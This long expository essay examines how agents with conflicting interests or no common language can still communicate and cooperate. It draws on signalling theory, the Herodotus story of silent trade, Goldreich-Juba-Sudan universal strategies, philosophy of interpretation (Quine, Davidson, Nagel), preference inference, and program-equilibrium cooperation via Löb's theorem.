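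When the conflict is milder, a changing code can be more useful than a stable one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaced the biased engineer with a simple learning algorithm, which estimates each message's payoff in each state and mostly sends the one with the highest estimate. The paper found that a biased algorithm never settles on a code. In the simulations, it keeps inflating its reports of low and middling states while using one message for all the high ones. The reports are still highly informative at any moment, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

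This result assumes that the receiver always knows the algorithm's current code and responds to it optimally. A council that took a few months to notice each round of inflation would do worse. The limit of three messages for a bias of $50,000 therefore applies to stable codes, and a receiver who can keep up with a shifting code may learn more.

### What can replace common interest

A signal can be credible despite a conflict of interest if it is harder to send falsely than honestly. The economist Michael Spence proposed this for job markets in 1973, and Amotz Zahavi independently applied the idea to mate choice in animals in 1975. Suppose a job requires a certificate from a difficult course. The job is worth 5 units to any applicant, and the effort of the course is equivalent to losing 2 units for a capable applicant and 7 for an incapable one. Only capable applicants will take the course,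 so an employer can trust the certificate even if the course teaches nothing useful.

The course works as a signal only because it costs some people more than others. If it cost everyone 2, everyone would take it, and if it cost everyone 7, nobody would. A cost that doesn't depend on the truth can even prevent communication between agents who agree completely. In one of Skyrms's examples, one of two signals costs the sender 0.3, and attending to signals costs the receiver 0.1. A population in which senders always use the free signal and receivers ignore it is then stable. If each signal is instead free in one state and costs 0.3 in the other, that population is no longer stable.

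Honest senders must bear the cost of a costly signal, and the signal stops working when the stakes rise. If the job were worth 8, incapable applicants would take the course too. It is also uncertain how much honest communication depends on costs. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, which reports a laboratory experiment with human participants, notes that experiments had not yet established whether people's signals must be costly to be honest.

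Penalties for lying avoid some of this waste, because a sender who tells the truth incurs no penalty. But a penalty that is small for small lies won't eliminate them. Suppose the engineer with the $50,000 bias also suffers a loss of half the square of any exaggeration. In one equilibrium, over most of the range, the engineer overstates the cost by $100,000 and the council subtracts $100,000, so the council learns exactly what the bridge needs. The engineer gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because the council would subtract $100,000 from an honest figure too. Near the top of the scale, the engineer has no room left to exaggerate, so the reports become vague again.

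Penalties also require someone to find out what the bridge really needed and to punish the engineer for a false report. And the two sides must agree in advance on what a report means, because nobody can show that a sender lied in a code with no settled meaning. The urn learners start with no code, so they could not use penalties.

Repeated dealings can keep signals honest without an outside enforcer. Suppose a lie gains the sender 2 today, but the receiver then stops listening, and the sender loses 1 in every later encounter. The sender gains nothing overall by lying if it expects at least two more encounters, which means that after each one the chance of another must be at least two thirds. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) show in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* that repetition can sustain honest signals that take little effort, even when the two sides have conflicting interests and no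 interest in coordinating. They suggest the calls of female rhesus macaques as an example. The receiver must be able to discover the lie and recognise the liar, though, and must have something to offer that the sender will want later. A tourist buying a watch from a street seller may have none of these protections.

### Does signalling need a shared goal?

Signalling costs, penalties and repetition can all be seen as ways of creating common interest. They change which signals are worth sending without changing the sender's underlying aims. An incapable applicant still wants the job, but no longer wants to send the signal that would secure it. So it is more accurate to say that signalling needs some common interest once all of a signal's consequences are counted than to say that the two sides must want similar things from the start.

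Many philosophers have thought that communication requires more than this. Paul Grice held that people in a conversation follow a cooperative principle, each contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange calls for. This plausibly describes friendly conversation. Planer and Godfrey-Smith contrast it with a weaker view, held by Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber, that a speaker need only want to be understood and a listener need only want to understand. The listener can then understand a claim without believing it.

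Even that weaker requirement is too strong for signalling in general. The urn learners have no wish to understand or be understood. They repeat whatever has been rewarded, and a code emerges because the same events reward both. The rewards can be entirely different, as when the hunter gets honey and the honeyguide gets wax. The engineer and the council are more sophisticated, and the council must know roughly how biased the engineer is, but they still want different outcomes for every bridge they discuss.

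## Can agents with no common language find a way to deal with each other?

The engineer and the council disagreed about how much to spend on the bridge, but both understood a figure in dollars. Strangers who meet on a foreign shore may not share even that. Herodotus, in his *Histories* (fifth century BC), repeats a Carthaginian story about how such strangers traded.

Carthaginian ships sail past the Strait of Gibraltar to a stretch of African coast. The crews lay their cargo along the beach, go back aboard and light a smoky fire. The local people see the smoke, come down to the sea, put gold beside the goods and withdraw. The Carthaginians land again to look at the gold. If they think it is worth as much as the cargo, they take it and leave. If not, they go back to their ships and wait, and the local people add more gold until the sailors are satisfied. Neither side cheats. The Carthaginians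 don't touch the gold until there is enough of it, and the local people leave the goods alone until the sailors have taken the gold.

The traders use signals instead of speech. Smoke means goods have arrived, and untouched gold means the offer is too low. Both sides can see what is on offer, and neither loses much if an offer is rejected, because each still has what it brought.

Historians doubt it happened quite like this. *History as Contagion?* (Harrison, 2022) reviews many similar stories of "silent trade". The fourteenth-century traveller Ibn Battuta, for example, heard of merchants who left their wares in a land of darkness and returned to find furs beside them, without learning whether they were dealing with men or spirits. Some historians of Africa dismiss silent trade as a "primitivist myth" built on hearsay, borrowing and misunderstanding. The anthropologist James Woodburn thinks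 that vulnerable groups did have good reason to avoid strangers, but that storytellers may have turned occasions when nobody happened to talk into a rule against talking.

Harrison also notes that such a trade could easily go wrong. Nothing in the story stops the local people from leaving with their gold, or the Carthaginians from holding out for an absurd amount. In an account from Timor, the traders put out only small quantities at a time, which limited what either side could lose.

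Herodotus is therefore weak evidence that silent trade took place. The procedure he describes could still work if both sides already knew it, but it is less clear how they could arrive at it without a shared language.

### The printer problem

Computers face a similar difficulty. A laptop may have to print a picture on an unfamiliar printer with no information about which format the printer accepts. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication doesn't help, because it deals with noise on the line and assumes that both ends already share a code. Some recent work on conveying meaning keeps this assumption. In *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022), for instance, the sender and receiver construct their messages in an agreed language.

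*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) does not assume that agents share a language. It treats communication as a means to an end, much as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein did when he imagined a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one. On this approach, the builder has communicated successfully if the assistant brings the slab.

Their model has a user (the laptop), a server (the printer) and a world (everything else). In each round, each of the three receives messages from the other two, updates its internal state and sends new messages. The rule it follows in doing this is called its strategy, and may involve chance. Messages to the world represent actions, such as putting ink on paper, and messages from the world represent observations.

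Goldreich and colleagues define a goal as a description of how the world can behave, together with a referee, an imaginary judge who looks at the world's whole history and declares success or failure. They concentrate on goals that never end, such as printing one page after another, where the referee can also give verdicts along the way. The user succeeds if the referee keeps giving verdicts and only finitely many of them are failures. For example, a laptop that misprints its first 500 pages but prints every later page correctly has achieved its goal.

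A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it, whatever state the system starts in. For example, a printer is helpful if it works for some computer with the right driver, even if our laptop has no information about which driver that is.

Helpfulness alone isn't enough for agents with no common language to deal with each other. Suppose a laptop sends a black-and-white picture to a printer one dot at a time. Printer A prints a black dot for 1 and a white dot for 0, and printer B does the reverse. Both are helpful, but if the laptop receives no feedback, no single strategy works with both, because the laptop would send the same signals to either printer, and any signal that produces the right dot on one produces the wrong dot on the other. If the laptop kept sending dots forever, at least one of the printers would make infinitely many mistakes.

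The laptop can solve this problem if it learns whether each dot came out correctly. It can assume it is connected to printer A and switch to the opposite code if the first dot is wrong.

### Sensing and the universal strategy

Goldreich and colleagues call this ability to check for progress "sensing". Formally, it is a yes-or-no signal that the user computes from what it has observed so far, and it must be both safe and viable. Sensing is safe if a user that keeps failing keeps getting "no", whatever server it is dealing with. It is viable if a user with the right strategy for its server stops getting "no" after a limited time. A useless signal could meet either condition alone, since a constant "no" is safe and a constant "yes" is viable.

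In their main theorem, Goldreich and colleagues proved that there is a universal strategy, one that achieves the goal with every server in a class, if two conditions hold. The first is that for each server in the class, some user strategy comes with sensing that is viable with that server and safe with all of them. The second is that the user can list the candidate strategies and calculate how long each needs to show that it works.

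The universal strategy works through the list as follows:

1. Use the first strategy for a grace period and disregard any "no". Earlier messages may have left the printer in a bad state, and it needs time to recover.
2. After the grace period, keep using the strategy for as long as sensing gives "yes".
3. At the first "no", move to the next strategy on the list and start again.

To see why this works, suppose the sixth strategy on the list is the right one for the printer. If the user reaches it, viability ensures that "no" stops arriving by the end of the grace period, so the user never moves on to the seventh. The user therefore settles on one of the first six strategies. If it settles on an earlier one, say the fourth, "no" must have stopped arriving there too. Safe sensing would have kept giving "no" if the failures had continued, so the fourth strategy must also be working.

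For example, a printer might ignore any message that doesn't begin with 1, and otherwise print the opposite of the second digit. The laptop's list might begin with sending each digit of the picture alone, its opposite alone, 0 followed by the digit, 0 followed by the opposite, 1 followed by the digit, and 1 followed by the opposite. The first four produce a blank page, and the fifth produces a negative of the picture. The sixth prints the picture correctly, so the laptop stops searching.

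If sensing is sometimes wrong, the user might abandon a good strategy by mistake. The user can recover from this by repeatedly returning to the start of the list, trying strategies 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each one gets unlimited chances.

The laptop needs very little understanding for any of this. By the end, it can predict that certain messages will produce the right dots, but it may never identify the printer. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a tourist who asks a resident for directions in a city whose language the tourist doesn't know. The tourist can reach the destination without learning the many words that never come up in directions.

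### Doing without an interpreter

Suppose the tourist could reach the destination with an interpreter, who translates the questions into the local language and the answers back. Together, the tourist and the interpreter form another user strategy. If a program could carry out that strategy, that program is on the list of all possible programs, and the universal strategy will eventually try it unless it settles earlier on another program that works. The tourist therefore doesn't need an interpreter, as long as sensing is available and a finite number of wrong turns is acceptable.

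Goldreich and colleagues make the broader claim in their introduction that if an interpreter would enable two parties to achieve their respective goals, which may be different, they can do so without one after finitely many errors. This works for different goals because each side has to detect only its own progress. The Carthaginians can weigh the gold and the local people can examine the cargo, and neither has to know what the other will do with what it receives.

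The proofs cover only cases where one party, the user, has a goal and the other, the server, is there to be used. When both sides are searching for a method that works, they may keep missing each other, like two people in a corridor who both step left and then both step right. A user could prevent this by keeping to each method until the other side had tried all of its own, but that requires the other side's list to be fairly short.

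### What the search costs

The universal strategy can be extremely slow. Suppose a printer responds only to messages that begin with a particular string of 20 binary digits, or bits, and the laptop doesn't have the string. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible strings, and in the worst case the laptop must try them all. At one attempt per second, this takes about 12 days. With a 40-bit string, it would take almost 35,000 years.

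No cleverer strategy can avoid this. Until the laptop sends the right prefix, the printer behaves exactly as if it were broken, so each failure rules out only one possibility. Goldreich and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the number of errors. Suppose the prefix is ℓ bits chosen at random, and the laptop makes 2^(ℓ−1) attempts, half the number of possible prefixes. The chance that it has still not found the prefix is at least one half, and in that case every attempt was an error. The expected number of errors is therefore at least half of 2^(ℓ−1), or 2^(ℓ−2), which is 262,144 for 20 bits. Since this is an average over all prefixes, any strategy must do at least this badly on at least one prefix.

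This version of the proof assumes the referee gives a verdict in every round. If the referee can postpone verdicts, a long delay may count as only one error, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 2^((ℓ−3)/2). For a 20-bit prefix, that is only about 362, but it still doubles with every two bits added.

The search can be much faster when each failure gives more information. If the printer lit a lamp for each correct bit, the laptop could work out the 20 bits one at a time, with at most 20 wrong guesses. A similar search is possible even if the user learns only whether each reply worked. Suppose there are two possible replies in every round and the user is considering 1,048,576 rules for choosing between them, one of which always works. The user gives the reply that most of the remaining rules lead to. If it fails, every rule that led to it is wrong, so the user can eliminate at least half of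 the remaining rules. After at most 20 failures, only the right rule can be left.

Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, showed that for a class of simple goals, finding a way to communicate is the same problem as learning an unknown rule from right-or-wrong feedback. Any efficient method for one is therefore an efficient method for the other. In these goals, each round is a separate task and the user gets feedback almost immediately. For some simple rules, such as adding up weighted inputs and answering "yes" if the total passes a threshold, the number of errors no longer grows exponentially with the length of the rule's description. For more complicated rules, they found that users need richer feedback than yes or no.

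### Starting from compatible beliefs

Most tourists who don't speak the local language would point at a map or say the name of a famous building rather than make random noises, because they expect residents to have dealt with tourists before. Juba and Sudan developed this idea in later work on "compatible beliefs". Sudan's summary of the result is that communication becomes more efficient as the two sides become more compatible.

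We can treat beliefs here as probabilities. The server's designer has some idea of what a typical user will do and makes sure that such users can succeed quickly, while the user has some idea of what designers expect. If the user tries the most likely strategies first, a strategy it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be among the first 1,000 it tries, because at most 1,000 strategies can be at least that likely. A user that correctly guessed the designer had chosen a date as the prefix would need far fewer attempts than one that considered every prefix equally likely.

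The advantage depends on those beliefs being roughly right. Juba and Vempala proved a partial converse, that a user can deal efficiently with a whole class of servers it can't tell apart only if some common belief makes typical users efficient with all of them. They also note that the belief-based method suits tasks that end. It doesn't guarantee a finite number of errors in an endless series of tasks.

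Suppose a sender and receiver both know how to construct an efficient code, which gives the shortest signals to the most likely messages, but they disagree about which messages are likely. Sudan reports that if their probability estimates for each message differ by a factor of at most 2^Δ, they can still communicate using at most 2Δ extra bits per message on average, plus a fixed constant. If the estimates differ by up to a factor of eight, Δ is 3 and they need at most 6 extra bits on average, plus the constant. The method requires a shared source of random numbers, so the two sides must have something in common before they start.

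### When trial and error fails

No search can succeed with a partner that helps nobody. If the people on the beach want nothing that the Carthaginians carry, no arrangement of the goods will get them to offer gold. Agents can therefore do without a common language more easily than without a common interest. The partner need not be kind. A shopkeeper who serves anyone with money counts as helpful, because paying can be part of the user's strategy.

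A hostile partner might try to make failure look like success. Goldreich and colleagues proved that if sensing works quickly and reliably with a wide enough range of helpful servers, it also works with servers that help nobody. This is because a helpful server can behave in any way until it receives the right kind of message, so for any limited period it can look exactly like a hostile one. The user can avoid being fooled but may never find out whether help was available, since a printer waiting for a long password looks the same as a broken one.

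The user must also be able to recover from its own mistakes. Goldreich and colleagues defend acting on guesses by pointing out that wrong guesses do limited damage, while an agent that waits for certainty may wait forever. This is persuasive when a mistake only wastes a sheet of paper, but less so when a mistake can't be undone. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes is not helpful by their definition, because the right code no longer works once the card is gone. A meeting between armed strangers could be like this too. If the Carthaginians misread a gesture and killed someone, the local people might never return to the beach, even if the Carthaginians later improved their method.

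Finally, the user must usually be able to recognise success. Sudan's tourist can test an interpretation of the directions only by recognising the destination on arrival. Otherwise, the tourist could follow a wrong interpretation without finding out. In *A theory of goal-oriented communication*, the journal version of the paper, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2012) report that in certain settings sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. Late feedback also allows more mistakes. If the laptop receives feedback on each page only after printing another thousand, it may spoil a thousand pages before it detects that the format is wrong.

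Recognising success is often easier than achieving it. A laptop that can't find two numbers whose product is 8,051 can send the problem to a more powerful computer and check its answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying. Computer scientists have devised ways to check answers to much harder problems by sending the same computer further questions and comparing its replies. A user can therefore sense whether it has succeeded by using replies from a partner it has no reason to trust.

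Some goals also need no feedback, because wrong messages do no harm. A stranded sailor can call for help in every language he knows and will be rescued if someone understands one of the calls. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a universal strategy exists for certain repeated goals of this kind. In each session, the user tries a longer list of methods than in the last, and succeeds if any of them delivers the message. In bargaining, a wrong message can do harm, because the other side may accept an offer that the trader didn't intend.

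### Would alien minds share our ideas?

Shared ideas would give even complete strangers a place to start dealing with each other. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that all intelligent agents would probably have some ideas in common. Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals, and to manage scarce resources. An agent that can compare different uses of a resource already has much of what it needs to judge an offer of exchange.

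Minsky's second argument is that certain ideas are far simpler than any alternative that would do the same job, so almost any evolving mind will come across them. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all, in effect, counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

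Arithmetic is also hard to alter slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, and such a system would be useless for keeping track of real things. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or vastly more complicated, and that this is why people can communicate perfectly about numbers and aliens should be able to as well.

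Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". They assume that the aliens want to cooperate, and he accepts that we may be unable to communicate with minds so far beyond ours that we can't follow their concerns. A few thousand machines written in one notation are also weak evidence about all possible minds, because which procedures count as simple depends partly on the notation. But if he is right, strangers have some compatible beliefs before they meet, and can start with numbers and quantities instead of arbitrary signals.

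Sceptics reply that this is far from enough. According to an article in Nautilus, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave eminent scientists at a party a sample message for extraterrestrials, and they couldn't decipher it even though it came from another human. European scholars likewise made little progress reading Maya hieroglyphs through mathematics and astronomy, and eventually had to relate them to the spoken language. The artificial-life researcher Olaf Witkowski argues that communication requires so much shared knowledge and motivation that people might not even recognise an alien message.

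In both failures, the people reading the message could not try out a reply and see what happened. The failures are therefore good evidence that a single broadcast can't be relied on to be understood, but weaker evidence against contact in which each side can respond. Witkowski's proposal allows some response. He argues that staying alive is the only thing we can assume all living things want, so the way to get a very different creature's attention is to threaten it, and then perhaps to help it survive. The creature would probably react, which is a form of feedback, but this is a poor method when a mistake could be fatal to whoever makes the threat.

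### Why value alignment may need language

Some goals seem to require more than trial and error with simple signals. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that robust value alignment requires language. Value alignment here means bringing one agent's objectives into line with another's, especially an artificial agent's with people's.

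LaCroix starts from what economists call principal–agent problems, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has different interests and knows things that the other doesn't. In one of his examples, a customer ordering groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire, and the customer can't watch the grocer choose. LaCroix holds that value alignment has the same structure, and that both problems arise mainly because one side lacks information that the other has. Solving them therefore requires the two sides to exchange information, and harder cases require a richer means of doing so. He considers language uniquely rich because people can combine a limited number of words to express an unlimited number of meanings. He thinks the capacities that make language possible are necessary, but not any particular language.

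This is compatible with silent trade and the universal strategy, because both aim for less. A shopper at a market stall can pick out tomatoes, put back the soft ones and hold up coins without a word. The seller doesn't need to know what the shopper values, because the shopper inspects the result. An online customer, however, has to express a wish that covers cases neither side has foreseen, such as "ripe tomatoes, but only if they will last until Sunday, and otherwise peppers". The grocer needs to know more about what the customer values when the customer leaves more to the grocer's judgement.

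The weakest step in LaCroix's argument is the claim that only language is rich enough. A grocer who has served a customer for years might have learned her preferences from what she bought and sent back. Even if language is the richest single channel, observation, demonstration and correction together might be enough. The argument is more convincing for new or rare situations, where there is no past behaviour to learn from and a mistake would be too serious to use as a lesson. Language isn't a complete solution there either, because a grocer can understand an order perfectly and still send old tomatoes.

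## What does understanding the other's mind add?

Understanding can't replace common interest, as the example of the grocer's old tomatoes shows. But when two agents can gain from each other, knowing more about the other's mind may let them gain more. How much more depends on whether they know what the other experiences, what it wants and means, or only what it will do.

### What the bat argument denies

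Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel assumes that bats are conscious. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, sending out high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. Sonar works unlike any human sense, so we have no reason to suppose it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

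Nagel argues that imagining himself flying around at dusk, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down all day tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. A full description of the bat's brain and behaviour wouldn't tell him what the bat's experience is like either, because creatures with quite different senses could all understand that description, whereas the character of an experience is tied to a particular point of view.

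Nagel accepts that bats have experiences, and he thinks we can reasonably infer from their anatomy and behaviour that they feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But he argues that we don't know the specific character of those experiences. The same barrier can separate two people, and Nagel says he has no access to what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth. He leaves open whether minds are physical, concluding only that nobody yet understands how they could be.

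A keeper can still learn what a bat seeks and avoids. For example, the keeper can put moths at one feeder and beetles at another, swap the feeders, and see which food the bat follows. If it follows the moths, the keeper can make them harder and harder to reach until the bat settles for beetles, which gives a rough measure of how much it prefers moths. Nagel's argument therefore limits experiential understanding but not predictive understanding. It doesn't limit interpretive understanding either, although that has its own difficulties.

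### Working out what a stranger means

The philosopher W. V. Quine described one of those difficulties in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist without an interpreter lives among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when people seem to agree.

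A linguist's guess that "gavagai" means "rabbit" may pass every test without ruling out other translations. People who used the word for an undetached part of a rabbit, or for a brief stage in a rabbit's life, would agree that it applied on all the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Pointing doesn't settle the meaning either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could keep the rival translation by rendering that word as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

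Many philosophers reject Quine's conclusion, but even if it is true, it does little harm to cooperation. A linguist who asks for a gavagai gets a rabbit under any of these translations. Quine accepted that in practice the linguist would choose "rabbit", assuming that short words tend to name objects that move as a whole. That assumption might fail with a creature that divided up the world differently.

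Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, raised a problem that affects what we should expect from a speaker. He imagines watching a ketch sail by when a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may have seen it clearly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We need to know what the companion believes to know what the companion means, and vice versa.

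Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and reasonably consistent. If a stranger utters a certain sentence mainly when it rains, the interpreter takes it to mean that it is raining, because taking it to mean that the sun is shining would make the stranger wrong most of the time. The interpreter can identify mistakes only against this background of agreement. Davidson thought interpretation required charity, because an interpreter who allowed that the speaker might be wrong about almost everything could give any sentence any meaning.

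Ludwig Wittgenstein seems more pessimistic. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Just before this, he describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions and failing to understand the people even after mastering their language. On a common reading, we could not understand the lion because words get their point from the activities that surround them, and we don't take part in the lion's. This is plausible for jokes, insults and promises, but less so for a report that there are buffalo by the river, which we could go and check.

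### Could a mind be too alien to interpret?

Davidson would have objected to the lion differently. If we could make nothing of its noises, we would have no reason to call them talk. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argues that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. Since interpreting a creature means finding that it agrees with us about most things, he concludes that we can make no sense of a language, or a set of beliefs, wholly different from our own.

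This is a strong argument about which minds we could recognise. It shows that no other minds exist only if we could in principle interpret anything that has thoughts. In support of this condition, Davidson argues that in basic cases beliefs are about whatever usually causes them. On his view, a creature couldn't be wrong about nearly everything around it, because its supposed errors would turn out to be true beliefs about something else.

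That reply deals with a mind full of mistakes, but not with a mind that is mostly right about things we can't grasp. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel makes this point by imagining people whose mental age never passes nine. If one of them argued that the idea of truths beyond their understanding made no sense, he would be wrong, since ordinary adults understand many such truths. For all we know, some other creature might understand truths that we can't. Davidson's argument therefore limits what we can recognise but doesn't settle what exists.

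The condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. Most of the beliefs Davidson has in mind are ordinary, such as that stones are hard and that fire burns. A creature that hunts or builds in our surroundings must get many of these right, even if it wants things nobody else wants. We may be able to work even with a creature we can't interpret at all, because finding a signal by trial and error requires feedback, not a theory of what the other believes.

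### Opposite wants, identical conduct

Working out what an agent wants raises a similar problem, which charity about beliefs doesn't solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, scores each thing the agent might do in each situation. A planner, p, turns those scores into behavior and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

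Suppose a woman on the beach always takes cloth when the Carthaginians offer her a choice of cloth or beads. At least three pairs of wants and planners fit what she does:

| Value of cloth | Value of beads | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks whatever she values most | Cloth |
| 0 | 1 | Picks whatever she values least | Cloth |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cloth whatever its value | Cloth |

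Watching her for longer doesn't help, because an observer can extend each explanation to every choice she makes. The method in the second row works for any agent. If the observer reverses all the scores and also reverses the planner, so that it treats every score as its opposite, the two changes cancel out: (−p)(−R) = p(R).

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first row to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe a pair, and by that measure the two rows differ by little more than a couple of minus signs. For real people, a preference for simplicity may even favor the wrong account. An accurate account of a person has to include every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account in which people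 want to do exactly what they do, and never make mistakes, needs only a description of their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such empty accounts are among the simplest available, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the accurate account is more complex.

An observer therefore needs assumptions that can't be drawn from the conduct. A common one is that people usually choose what they value more, apart from random errors, which rules out the second row. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. A smoker who tries to quit and fails every day would look like someone who simply wants to smoke. Some researchers therefore estimate particular biases, such as short-sightedness, along with preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can often agree about each other's wants and mistakes only because they already share such assumptions.

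A very different agent may not fit those assumptions. Natural selection gives some reason to apply them to animals, since a species whose members regularly chose what harmed them would be unlikely to last. But an animal, like a person, doesn't necessarily want what helped its ancestors reproduce.

Looking inside the agent can help too. In another example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand that only an unlikely pair of tens would beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he holds the tens. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and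 calls when it is below half. But Quine's problem would arise again inside the program, because we would still have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one.

If the merchants on the beach only want gold, they don't need to know which row of the table is right, because every row predicts that the woman will take the cloth. A friend choosing her a present does need to know, because the friend should bring cloth if the first row is right and beads if the second is. So does anyone who claims that she gains from the trade. Nash measured each side's gain from its choices between gambles, which assumes that agents tend to choose what they want.

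### Cooperating with those who seem alike

Imperfect guesses about motives can still be useful. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's. The share depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the other player is a Reciprocator too:

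Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff to another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent assigns to j being of its own type. Bᵢⱼ starts at 0.5, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update it on new evidence.

Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He will do it if 3B is greater than 1, so he must think she has more than a one-in-three chance of being a Reciprocator. Before they meet, he thinks it 50 percent likely that she is a Reciprocator, 25 percent likely that she is selfish, and 25 percent likely that she is an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. About one action in forty is a slip. If Alice has the first chance to give and keeps her money, Bob's probability that she is selfish rises to about 96 percent, and he will give her nothing. If she gives, he thinks it about 66 percent likely that she is a Reciprocator and 33 percent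 likely that she is an altruist, because both types would normally give.

Alice's refusal doesn't always mean she is selfish. If Bob had refused first, a Reciprocator in her place would have taken him for a selfish player and refused as well. To tell retaliation from greed, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The agent avoids this regress by working out what an onlooker would believe after seeing only what both players saw.

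Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten players, made up of Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists, in which types that earned more tended to spread. Each encounter had newly generated options, costs and benefits, so a fixed rule such as "copy your partner's last move" couldn't be applied. When the same pair met once or twice, selfish players did best. With three or more meetings, Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine meetings, they remained the most common as long as fewer than about 30 percent of actions were errors.

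Reciprocators could also do well when no pair met twice, as long as enough other players were watching. They could tolerate slips in more than 20 percent of actions, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 percent of what they saw. Misperception does more damage because two players can form different beliefs while each assumes the other saw the same thing.

Fixed rules do apply in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the cooperative ones broke down when the error rate passed 10 percent. The Reciprocator still beat its rivals at two to three times that rate. When errors were few and games were long, players following fixed rules sustained cooperation without inferring motives. This suggests that understanding motives helps cooperation survive in a wider range of conditions but isn't necessary for it. The simulations don't isolate the effect of understanding, though, because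 a Reciprocator differs from a selfish player both in what it infers and in what it values.

The Reciprocator favours partners it judges to be like itself, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". They mean the comparison to cover only how each player values others' welfare, so two Reciprocators could have very different tastes in food or work. But the formula gives no weight to anyone of another type, so once a Reciprocator was sure its partner was an altruist, it would care no more for that partner than for a selfish one.

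It also starts with a list of possible types and assumes that each player picks its best option, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions like these can't be learned from behaviour. A partner whose motives weren't on the list would look like the closest type that was, so we can learn little from the results about meeting an alien agent.

### Reading the other side's program

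The Reciprocator needs repeated meetings or an audience, but agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with no audience. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other side defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

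The weakness is that the two texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would make the other defect. Programs written separately by two strangers with the same idea would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that responds to what the other program does rather than how its text reads. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also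 prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose that P is provable. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. By its own rule, each FairBot will therefore cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

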